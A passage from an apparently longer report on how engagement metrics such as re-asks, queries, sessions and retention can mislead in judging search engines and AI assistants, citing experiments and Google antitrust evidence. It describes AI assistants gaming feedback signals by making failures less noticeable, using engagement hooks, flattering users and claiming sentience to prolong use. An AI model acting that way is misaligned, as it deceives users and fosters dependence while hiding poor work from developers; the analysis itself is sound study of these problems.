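| Larger model, added errors | 86% | 96% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong AI judge, choose the better revision. For real complaints, it chose the fixed reply only 34% of the time when the larger model had written the revisions, and 54% when the smaller one had. For added errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. Revisions without feedback changed the style more often, and the judge seemed to favour such changes. It also did worse on errors that a similarly capable model had failed to fix on its own, which suggests that the two models miss the same kinds of error.

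The evidence from added errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints. When the researchers checked by hand whether revisions had fixed the problem, their judgments matched the automatic check closely on added errors (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only weakly on real complaints (0.24). The feedback on added errors was unusually good because the model that wrote it had created the errors and had the correct answers. Feedback that indicated only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a user gives by repeating a question, raised the larger model's success rate by about 3 percentage points and the smaller one's by about 10.

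This weakens one part of the sceptical case. Liu and colleagues had also used a reward model to compare the new replies directly. Given only the user's first message, the model rated the reply written using the complaint higher 19% of the time. Given the complaint as well, it did so 48% of the time. Evaluators clearly miss some of the value of feedback if they don't know what the user wanted.

It doesn't settle the question of training, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised replies but did not train a model on them. A biased judge could explain some of the lower WildBench scores, but so could the tendency to add things nobody asked for. For now, there is much better evidence that a complaint helps to repair the reply it refers to than that it helps with the next user's question.

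### Polite users and invisible failures

Most of these experiments involve one or a few rounds of training, but *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied a small model that kept learning from users' reactions every night. The model mainly shopped for simulated customers in an artificial online store. Each night it trained on the day's attempts that had apparently gone well, and each run started again from the same model. When it learned from the true outcomes, its score on a fixed exam rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

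In other runs, a separate model judged from each customer's reaction whether the attempt had succeeded. An early version of this judge mistook politeness for approval. When the assistant failed to buy one customer's shoes, the customer warmly thanked it for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score. In three of the five runs with this version, the assistant learned from such messages on the first night. Its exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, because it had stopped buying anything.

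Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Clear verdicts were so rare that the model learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp could not determine whether this caused the decline.

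The same reader failed in a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the agent had changed their bookings correctly. It understood their thanks, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. A better reader of messages would not have helped with the bookings, because the customers did not know that anything was wrong. Learning from the reader's judgments lowered the larger of two models from 23% to 4% of exam tasks completed. Learning from true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the reader's errors were not the only problem. All the customers in these experiments were simulated, and real people may be more or less polite.

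### Fewer repeated questions without better answers

*Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes using re-asks as a training signal. A classifier labels the user's next message as either a refinement, which tries to fix a failed reply, or a follow-up, which counts as a sign that the user's goal was met. Training then makes replies that lead to refinements less likely.

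A model can achieve this either by answering better or by making its failures harder to notice. The table compares the two possibilities using the earlier example of an assistant that gives 1,000 answers. In the last column, the failed answers sound more convincing, so users re-ask after only 30% of them instead of half.

| | Original assistant | Half as many failures | More convincing failures |
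|---|---|---|---|
| Failed answers | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Failures that users re-ask | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Good answers with a similar follow-up | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Re-asks per 100 answers | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Silent failures | 100 | 50 | 140 |

The re-ask rate falls by the same amount in both cases, so a developer who saw only that rate could not tell whether the assistant had halved its failures or hidden 40 more of them.

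An assistant could lower the rate in other ways. It could end every reply with an offer, such as turning the answer into a table, so that a dissatisfied user's next message is "yes please" rather than a complaint. It could cover five interpretations of a question at length and leave the user to find the right one. It could also be so unhelpful that people give up after one attempt.

One safeguard is to make the user's effort a small part of a reward that mostly depends on getting the task right. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant on mathematics, coding and writing with this reward:

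Reward = task score − 0.01 × user effort

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The effort measure combines the number of the user's messages with the length of both sides' messages. The penalty for even the most laborious conversation is therefore only a hundredth of the reward for a perfect result, so the assistant gains little by ending a conversation early with a worse answer.

They also trained the assistant to predict the user's reply to each draft and to revise the draft before showing it. With this training, users wrote 8% fewer replies in coding tasks and 17% fewer in writing tasks than with the same reward alone, and the task scores rose. The users were again simulated. The safeguard also depends on having a task score, such as the share of a program's tests that pass, and developers have no such score for most everyday conversations.

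## Counting queries and sessions

People who get poor results tend to search again, so a worse search engine can receive more queries than a better one. Kohavi and colleagues report that when a bug in an experiment gave some Bing users very poor results, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals at the time, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug would have looked like a success if they had judged it by its short-term effect on queries and revenue.

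Queries rose because people whose first search failed had to try different words. Microsoft counted distinct queries, so entering the same words twice in a row within half an hour counted only once.

The extra queries alone would have raised revenue by about 10%. Revenue rose by 30%, so each query also earned about 18% more (1.30 / 1.10 = 1.18). The bug had made the ordinary results worse, which made the ads more relevant by comparison, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money at first but gradually loses customers.

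### Splitting the query count

Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three terms:

Queries = Users × (Sessions / User) × (Queries / Session)

The equation is always true, because users and sessions cancel out. It is useful because the three terms mean different things.

An A/B test can't show whether a change attracts more users, since the company decides how many people see each version. If the group sizes differ much from the plan, the most likely explanation is a bug. Kohavi and colleagues assume that a better service will eventually attract more users, but they have to judge each change by the other two terms.

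Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back with new needs. Kohavi and colleagues made this metric a key part of Bing's overall evaluation criterion. Queries per session should usually fall, because people want to finish their task quickly. But it also falls when people give up sooner. The table shows both cases for 100 sessions with one task each, using invented numbers.

| | Original | Better results | More people give up |
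|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Completed tasks | 80 | 85 | 60 |
| Queries per completed task | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

Queries per session can't distinguish the two changes. Queries per completed task can, but a log doesn't record which tasks people completed.

A session can also contain more than one task. Someone who looks up a train time and then finds a plumber within half an hour has completed two tasks in one session. If people start to trust a search engine with more tasks, its queries per session may rise for a good reason. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to identify tasks.

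Sessions per user and queries per session can move in opposite directions. Suppose the average user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. A change to the ranking then makes answers harder to find, and the average user now has 9.8 sessions with 2.25 queries each, for a total of 22.05 queries. Queries have risen by 10.25% while sessions have fallen by 2%. A team would ship the change if it judged by queries but reject it if it judged by sessions.

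The fall in sessions is small compared with the rise in queries, but it may continue after the test ends. If sessions kept falling by 2% a month while queries per session stayed at 2.25, total queries would drop below their original level in the sixth month. A two-week test would show only the increase in queries. Sessions per user is a better guide to what happens later, although it changes slowly and has other weaknesses.

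A search engine that buys ads to attract visitors can make the same mistake if it values each ad by the number of queries in the session that follows. Kohavi and colleagues warn that long sessions may come from frustrated people whom the ad sent to a mediocre results page.

### Google's dispute over query growth

Google's executives argued about query counts in 2019, and a US antitrust trial later made the argument public. Ben Gomes, the head of search in 2019, testified that he had never liked queries as a measure of growth, because some changes that are good for users lower the number of queries (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023).

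The Justice Department also released emails from February 2019 in which Gomes and his colleagues discussed a company goal to increase commercial queries by 2% that year. Shashi Thakur, who led much of search engineering, compared Google to a shopping mall. Each store was a user's task, each product the user looked at was a query, and each purchase was a click on an ad. Thakur's team wanted people to visit the mall often and to get through each store efficiently, which might mean looking at fewer products per visit. He expected this to produce more queries in the long term, but possibly fewer at first.

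Nick Fox, the head of product for search, suggested that only changes that raised queries should count towards the goal, not those that made searching more efficient. He wanted to separate the team's work from background changes in demand. Thakur objected that both kinds of change affected the same product and the same users. Under Fox's rule, a team that added 3% to queries with one change and removed 2% with another would report growth of 3%. It would also get no credit for the second change, even if users preferred it.

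The ads team soon declared weak search revenue a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem. One cause it listed was query growth well behind forecast. According to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, the emergency lasted seven weeks, and engineers from search and the Chrome browser had to work out why queries had slowed. When it ended, Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, wrote that Google still needed "drastic steps on the query side".

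Gomes drafted an annoyed reply. "We could increase queries quite easily in the short term in user-negative ways," he wrote, giving examples such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. He showed the draft to two colleagues but testified that he didn't believe he had sent it to Raghavan. He also testified that Google "would never do" the things he had listed. A Google spokesperson told reporters that its ads systems do not affect its ordinary search results.

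In the same draft, Gomes wrote that using queries to decide what to launch would have a bad effect even if the company had decided not to do the bad things. Suppose a team tests several well-meant changes. Some raise queries because people discover new uses for search, and others because they make an answer slightly harder to find. If the team launches whatever raises queries, it will launch both kinds and reject a change that lowers queries by answering people's questions faster.

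Something similar happened with Chrome. In emails from April and May 2019, Dischler, the ads executive who had announced the code yellow, and several others discussed changes to Chrome's address bar that had been live for seven months and had reduced searches. Anil Sabharwal, who spoke for the Chrome team, wrote that they all agreed undoing the changes would be worse for users. Some people in a test without the changes had reported their absence as a bug. Sabharwal offered other ways to increase searches, such as better suggestions in the address bar. But queries and revenue were below plan, so Dischler asked whether to reconsider undoing the changes anyway, and the emails end without resolving that question.

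Sabharwal also wrote that, in hindsight, the company probably would not have launched the changes until it could offset them with others that increased searches. The query target thus gave executives a reason to regret launching changes they thought were better for users. It also gave them a reason to consider turning off spelling correction, which they thought would be worse for users, although nobody did so.

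### Counting needs instead of queries

In November 2018, Gomes wrote that growth was the right aim, but that Google should first translate it into a benefit to users. In 2019 he and Raghavan agreed on a metric intended to do this. It counts semantic user needs (SUNs), which are groups of queries with similar meanings within one visit, so rewording a query doesn't add to the count. The table applies the metric to searches like those that a lawyer and Gomes discussed at the trial. The third row is an invented example.

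| Searches in one visit | Queries | SUNs | Did the person get what they needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halloween costume" | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "costume", then "Halloween costume" | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| "costume", "Halloween costume", "kids Halloween costume" | 3 | 1 | No, they gave up |
| "Halloween costume", then "D.C. restaurant" | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Counting SUNs removes the reward for making people try again. If Google improves its results so that the person in the second row needs only one query, queries fall and SUNs stay the same. If that person is pleased enough to look for a restaurant too, SUNs rise. SUNs are close to the count of tasks that Kohavi and colleagues wanted.

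The first three rows all count as one SUN, though, including the one where the person gave up. Gomes testified that the metric showed how useful Google was for a variety of needs but did not quite measure the user's experience. A failure lowers the count only later, if people stop using Google for that kind of need.

The metric also depends on how well the system groups queries. Someone who can't find a costume to buy may search for "how to sew a ghost". If the system treats this as a new need, the failed search still raises the count. If it groups queries too broadly, it will miss some new needs.

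### Messages per conversation and messages per need

The number of messages people send to an assistant splits up in the same way, into users, conversations per user and messages per conversation. One conversation can cover several needs, so it helps to split the last term again:

Messages = Users × (Conversations / User) × (Needs / Conversation) × (Messages / Need)

Suppose the average user starts 10 conversations a month, with 1.5 needs in each and 3 messages for each need. The table shows three ways the number of messages could rise by 20%.

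| Change | Conversations | Needs per conversation | Messages per need | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 45 |
| People come back more often | 12 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 54 |
| People bring more needs each time | 10 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 54 |
| Each need takes more messages | 10 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 54 |

The second and third rows probably describe a more useful assistant. The last row could describe an assistant that keeps misunderstanding people, or one that helps them with harder problems.

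*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations with five assistants, shows that the number of goals per conversation varies between services. A language model listed the separate goals in each conversation, and the median was two for ChatGPT and Claude and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. An automated score of how fully each conversation met the user's goals had a median of 1.0, the maximum, for ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, 0.90 for Grok and 0.83 for Gemini. Perplexity users typically brought fewer goals to a conversation than ChatGPT users, but the two assistants met those goals about equally well by this measure. Comparing the services by messages per conversation would partly compare what people use them for.

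Extra messages for a single need can also be worthwhile. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary assistant with one that asked people about their situation. The second assistant might ask whether a rash came with other symptoms, and a user could reply "I have painful itching". People gave it this kind of detail much more often than they gave the ordinary assistant. With the ordinary assistant, they were more likely to add a question of their own, change the subject or end the conversation earlier. A team that wanted short conversations would prefer the ordinary assistant, even if it missed a symptom that changed what the person should do.

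However, longer conversations don't necessarily achieve more. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), 107 people set goals with a chatbot's help in sessions that averaged 22 minutes. The chatbot helped them make more progress than a control group. Among the chatbot users, later progress had almost no correlation with session length (0.09) or the number of messages (0.01). A study of this size could miss a modest relationship, but its results don't support using either number as a proxy for progress.

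People who had longer sessions felt more accountable, and people who sent more messages had more specific goals. A company that measured accountability and goal specificity instead of progress might conclude that longer conversations were working, even though the people who had them got no closer to their goals than anyone else.

Time spent is also a flawed measure because it includes the time the assistant takes to work. If the assistant needs ten minutes to write a report, the conversation lasts ten minutes longer, whether or not the user is watching. A faster model would reduce time spent and leave the user better off.

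### Assistants that prolong conversations

Unlike a page of search results, an assistant can ask people to stay. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "engagement hook" for any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Responding to a user's "goodnight" by asking what is really on their mind would probably count.

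The benchmark tests for engagement hooks and eight other behaviours, including flattery and claims to have feelings. It has 969 opening messages. A third are real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest are close rewrites. An AI judge checks each reply for the behaviours the message is likely to provoke. Grok 3 failed 67.3% of these checks, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%, the lowest rate of the 26 models tested. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok 4.7 on a general index of ability.

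These rates combine all nine behaviours, so they don't show how often each model uses engagement hooks. They also overstate how common the behaviours are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that had provoked at least one of them in an older model. A benchmark of replies can detect attempts to prolong a conversation, but it can't show whether they make users stay longer.

Records of real conversations show how long people stayed, but not why. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself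 as sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer.

The comparison controlled for each message's relative position in its conversation. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, while one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. The result therefore mostly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Romance may have kept people talking, or long conversations may have become romantic. In either case, a company that measured success by message count would have counted these users among its best served.

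People who want to harm a service can also raise its message count. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft designed for casual conversation. During one six-day attack, more than 900 people looking for weaknesses sent it almost 200,000 messages, or around 200 each. Even in normal use, people who came for sexual conversation or to provoke Zo had the most exchanges per session. People who wanted companionship ranked third on that measure but had the most sessions. Messages also increased for a much better reason, because some people who asked Zo for advice came back to report how it had turned out.

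The tenth of users with the most sessions had shorter sessions than average, and the tenth with the longest average sessions came back less often. The second finding may be partly a statistical effect. Someone who tried Zo once and talked for an hour has a very high average, while a regular user's long and short sessions balance out. People who confided in Zo at length may also have been disappointed when it remembered nothing the next day.

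In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had social chatbots on Chai Research's platform give replies that a model predicted would keep people engaged. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made the average conversation up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. More entertaining replies could have caused both increases, so the tests don't show that longer conversations bring people back. People also use social chatbots to chat, so a longer conversation may be what they want. If conversations about tax forms became 70% longer, the assistant would more likely have become worse at explaining them.

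## Return visits and long-term use

If people come back to a search engine because it served them well, a company can judge its service by counting return visits. Bing's researchers used this idea when they made sessions per user a key part of their overall evaluation criterion. Retention, meaning whether and how often users come back over weeks or months, also covers people who never rate anything. But measuring it precisely takes a very large test, it is slow to change, and people come back for reasons other than satisfaction.

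### How many users a test needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of users that each group in an A/B test needs:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how much users differ from one another. The effect is the smallest difference between the two groups' averages that the team wants to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Teams usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which add up to 2.8. The formula squares this sum and doubles it because both groups' averages contain random error. The result is 15.7, which rounds to 16.

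Suppose the average user has 10 sessions a month, with a standard deviation of 12 because some people search all day and many hardly search at all. Detecting a 0.5% change, which is 0.05 sessions, requires 16 × 144 / 0.0025 = 921,600 users in each group.

| Smallest change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2% | 57,600 |
| 1% | 230,400 |
| 0.5% | 921,600 |
| 0.25% | 3,686,400 |

A longer test brings in more users and gives the effect time to grow, but it may not help much. If the average over two months is 20 sessions and the standard deviation is 24, a 0.5% change is 0.1 sessions, and the formula again gives 921,600 users per group. A company with 50,000 users per group can reliably detect only changes of about 2% or more, so "no significant change in return visits" is weak evidence that a new version did no harm.

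The team also has to divide by everyone originally assigned to the group. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that averages over active users can hide a loss of users. Suppose 50 people have 16 sessions each and another 50 have 4, for an average of 10. If 20 of the light users leave, total sessions fall from 1,000 to 920, but the average among those who remain rises to 11.5. Dividing by all 100 people gives 9.2.

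### Making search results worse on purpose

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, tested whether bad results drive people away. They enrolled 2.2 million US users of Bing for 47 days in early 2011 and gave about half of them rankings from an older, simpler system whose nDCG was about three points lower, presumably out of 100. In that system, a search for "yahoo email", for example, returned Yahoo's home page, a how-to article and a Wikipedia page ahead of anything that looked like the email service.

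The faster signals changed on the first day. People with the worse rankings entered 3.66 distinct queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the other group, and fewer of their queries led to a click of more than 30 seconds. But sessions per user rose for the first three days before starting to fall. The cumulative difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant, so the early rise may have been partly chance. Still, a team that looked only at sessions per user and stopped after three days could have concluded that the worse ranking was better.

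Over the whole experiment, people with the worse rankings searched on 4.500 days on average, 0.3% fewer than the 4.515 days in the other group. The time between a person's first and last active day was about the same in both groups, so there was no sign that worse rankings made more people leave altogether.

The average effect was small partly because many searches still showed the same top three results. Song and colleagues picked out about 450 queries whose top three results had become much worse. They compared 5,134 people who first encountered these worse results after the third week with 5,287 people who had entered such queries and received the normal results. Daily sessions fell by 5% in the first few days after the bad results, and by as much as 20% at the worst point. Distinct queries rose for about a week while people tried again, then dropped below the other group's level.

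The people who stayed also changed what they searched for. Navigational queries, such as "facebook", rose from around 40% of the total to as much as 64%. Apparently they still trusted Bing to find websites they knew, and may have taken harder questions elsewhere. A trip to Facebook and a difficult medical question count equally in sessions per user, so the metric understates this loss of trust.

Song and colleagues also tried to predict whether a person's sessions would rise or fall the following week. Past session counts alone did no better than guessing. A model that used 60 measures, including clicks, queries without clicks and session length, was right 72% of the time for people who had searched in every week and about two-thirds of the time for less frequent users with only a week of data. Clicks were among the most useful measures, so a team might notice a change in use earlier from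 signals like clicks than from session counts, even though those signals are less trustworthy on their own.

### Learning to ignore ads

People can also keep visiting as often as before while losing interest in part of the page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google researchers measured "ads blindness", where people learn to click on ads less. The reverse is "sightedness", where people learn that the ads are worth looking at.

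An ordinary A/B test cannot isolate this learning. Showing more ads also changes clicks immediately, and that effect is usually much larger than the learned one and varies with the season and other changes to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with statistical models and found it "basically impossible", so they changed the experiment.

They compared people who were seeing the same ads but had different histories. One way to do this is to run the test for months, then show both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference must come from what people learned earlier. This method gives no result until the test is over, so the researchers added another comparison. Each day, they sent the new ads to a fresh random sample of browsers that had almost always received the old ones, and compared them with browsers that had received the new ads all along.

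If people in the long-running group click on 4.7% of the ads, and people seeing the same ads for the first time that day click on 5.0%, the long-running group has learned to click 6% less. If the extra ads had raised total clicks by 4% at first, that gain would become a fall of about 2% (1.04 × 0.94 = 0.98).

For ten changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve that was steep at first and then flattened. Such a curve has a half-life, the time it takes to complete half of the eventual change:

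Share of the change completed after time t = 1 − 2^(−t / half-life)

With a half-life of 30 days, a two-week test would show only 28% of the eventual effect, and a three-month test would show 88%. That half-life is realistic for some services. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They gave a half-life of roughly a month for the effect of ranking changes on a social media service's daily user numbers. Learning can take much longer. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

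*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users learned from the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on. Quality meant the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. The researchers could therefore predict the long-term effect from quality measures available in a short test. Google added this prediction to the criterion it used to judge ad changes, and cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this was good for both users and the business.

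The researchers had very few observations for their model because each one required a study of about three months. They found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changes to the number or quality of ads. They also measured willingness to click on ads, which is weak evidence of whether people found what they had searched for.

### Predicting a switch to a rival

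Switching to a rival search engine mid-search is a more specific warning than a fall in visits. *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction* (Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which poor results caused 57% of switches. Another 26% happened for other reasons, including people wanting to check what they had found or learn more.

Yandex could see switches only among people who had installed its browser or toolbar. The researchers took 224,000 sessions from October 2014, all from people in this group who had switched at least once, and trained a model to predict which sessions contained a switch. The model used the text of the queries, the number of sessions the person had that day, and the order of actions such as short clicks, long clicks and quick new queries. Given one session with a switch and one without, it gave the session with the switch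 the higher probability about 72% of the time.

The metric, pSwitch, is the average predicted probability of switching to another search engine, taken over all sessions in a test group. It includes sessions from people who never use another search engine, on the assumption that a session that would make one person switch is also bad for someone who stays.

The researchers tried pSwitch and three other metrics on eight A/B tests. Experts had labelled five of the changes as improvements and three as degradations, including a return to a year-old ranking system.

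| Metric | Agreed with the experts | No significant difference | Contradicted the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| pSwitch | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Abandonment rate | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Sessions per user | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Time to first click | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Sessions per user never indicated the wrong direction, but it failed to detect six of the eight changes, including the year-old ranking. This fits the calculation above and Bing's experience with its own old ranking. Sessions per user had good directionality but poor sensitivity. pSwitch was more sensitive and also never indicated the wrong direction in these tests.

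A version of pSwitch that treated clicks on ads and special results separately produced one wrong result, because the search engine decides whether those items appear. Eight tests is also a small sample, and the experts' labels are opinions. The researchers also didn't check whether changes that lowered pSwitch led people to use Yandex more in later months.

### When a short test can predict a long-term effect

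A surrogate is a short-term measurement that predicts a long-term effect. Suppose people who click 10% more on a search engine in one week make 5% more visits six months later. If a new ranking raises clicks by 2%, this relationship predicts 1% more visits.

The prediction could be wrong even if the relationship in the old data is real. People with a lot of free time may both click more now and visit more later, in which case raising clicks would not bring anyone back. Or the new ranking may raise clicks by showing misleading extracts, which damage trust in ways the click count doesn't measure. A valid surrogate has to cause the later outcome and capture every route by which the change affects that outcome. The relationship also has to be the same for the new change as in the old data.

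Deliberately raising a surrogate can break its relationship with long-term use. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. The company could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the people who respond would not be the keen users whose behaviour produced the link.

Most product changes, such as a new ranking, stay in place after the test and keep affecting people, so behaviour in the first week doesn't reflect their full effect. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that accounts for this by estimating the long-term effect from the version each person received, their characteristics and their short-term behaviour. It outperformed existing methods on two experiments at the Chinese messaging service WeChat,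 each with more than a million users.

In practice, short tests usually get the direction right. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The workshop's participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the short-term value of the same metric. They thought that published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, since reversals make better stories. But reversals do cluster in certain kinds of change, and one of them is a change to the quality of content:

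| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than without the change |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking | After a month, people viewed about 0.4% more items | After two years, people were less active |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than without the change |

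In all three cases, the higher-quality version looked worse at first. A more accurate but less flattering assistant could do the same, and a team that relied on a short test would reject it. The 95% agreement at Netflix only partly reduces this concern, because it covers two months and a different kind of service. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, especially when they are obviously harmful, so they have less long-term evidence about serious damage.

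Some long-term effects don't show up in an ordinary A/B test, however long it runs. Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023), in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, tested a change that made Amazon's search show new products more often to learn which ones people liked. Purchases changed by −0.02%, indistinguishable from zero, when they randomly assigned users, but rose by 0.66% when they randomly assigned search queries instead. The ordinary test, which assigned users, missed the gain because the ranking used what it learned from one group to improve results for both. A developer that trains an assistant on conversations from both groups of an A/B test would have a similar problem.

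### Users who return despite worse results

Even a perfect forecast of retention is a poor measure of satisfaction if dissatisfied people keep coming back. Researchers once thought this unlikely in search. *Why searchers switch* (Guo, White and colleagues, 2011) describes the barrier to switching as low and cites work in which 70% of people used more than one search engine.

The US government's antitrust case against Google suggests that people may keep using a search engine even if its quality falls. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) found that Google had monopoly power in general search. According to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, the evidence included an internal Google study that found the company could lower the quality of its search results without losing revenue. Google also admitted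 that it changed its product without worrying that users might leave, which the court described as "something only a firm with monopoly power" could do.

The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts its earlier ruling that Google had maintained its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements. Such agreements make Google the default search engine on phones and in browsers. People may also have stayed out of habit, or because a worse Google still seemed better than the alternatives. Any of these reasons would keep people returning after Google's quality fell.

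Steady revenue doesn't prove that people kept returning, though. During the Bing bug described earlier, revenue rose even though people got very poor results. Google's study is therefore stronger evidence against using revenue to measure quality than against using retention. Google's admission bears more directly on retention, but it describes what the company feared users would do, and they might not have done it.

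Lock-in makes it misleading to compare retention between services. Bing's users could easily turn to Google in 2011, and those who received very bad results visited noticeably less often. The same fall in quality at a service with no obvious rival might hardly change visits. Within an A/B test, both groups have the same alternatives, so lock-in mainly makes the effect smaller. If it halves the effect from 0.5% to 0.25%, the test needs four times as many users, or about 3.7 million in each group.

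### Why people return to an assistant

Someone might return to an assistant because it fixed their spreadsheet, or because opening the app has become a habit. They might feel attached to it as a friend, or depend on it so much that they no longer trust themselves to write an email alone. All four count equally as retention. An assistant that remembers past conversations also creates some lock-in, since a user who switched to a rival would have to explain everything again.

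In the August 2025 statement mentioned earlier, OpenAI says it prioritises whether people did what they came to ChatGPT for over how long they spent there. It also says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is reasonable for the person with the spreadsheet, but a count of return visits alone can't distinguish that person from the other three.

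OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports two studies of the less practical reasons for returning. OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for emotional engagement in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, and surveyed some users. Such engagement was rare, and made up a large share of use only for a small group of heavy voice-mode users, who were more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab warn that averages over all users may hide effects on such a small group. A count of visits, however, gives heavy users far more weight than an average over users does.

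In the other study, MIT researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. After four weeks, the engaging voice had not led to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. But people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes on measures that included loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers did not control how long people used it, so heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

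Dependence was also hard to recognise from the subject of a conversation. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. Excluding emotional conversations from a company's retention figures would therefore not exclude dependence. Adults in the United States reported all these outcomes about themselves, and four weeks may be too short for some effects to appear.

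### Flattery and the intention to return

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flattering advice makes people want to come back. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves in it, and saw an AI reply that told them they were either right or wrong. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

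In both experiments, people who used the flattering model rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher and its replies 9% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. An expanded version in *Science* (2026), which covered three experiments and 2,405 people, again found that a single flattering interaction made people less willing to take responsibility.

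If people act on these intentions, flattery would raise retention while making the advice worse. But the experiments asked people about their intentions immediately after one interaction. People often don't follow through on their plans, and someone who follows the advice and loses a friend might change their mind about the assistant. The comparison in the live experiment was also extreme, because the other model had instructions to find the person's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the 13% may reflect that people dislike being scolded, and a tactful assistant that mentioned the other person's side might have lost fewer people.

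Asking people why they return may not solve the problem, because someone who comes back for reassurance may sincerely report coming back for good advice. Participants described the flattering model in terms like "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

### What retention can still show

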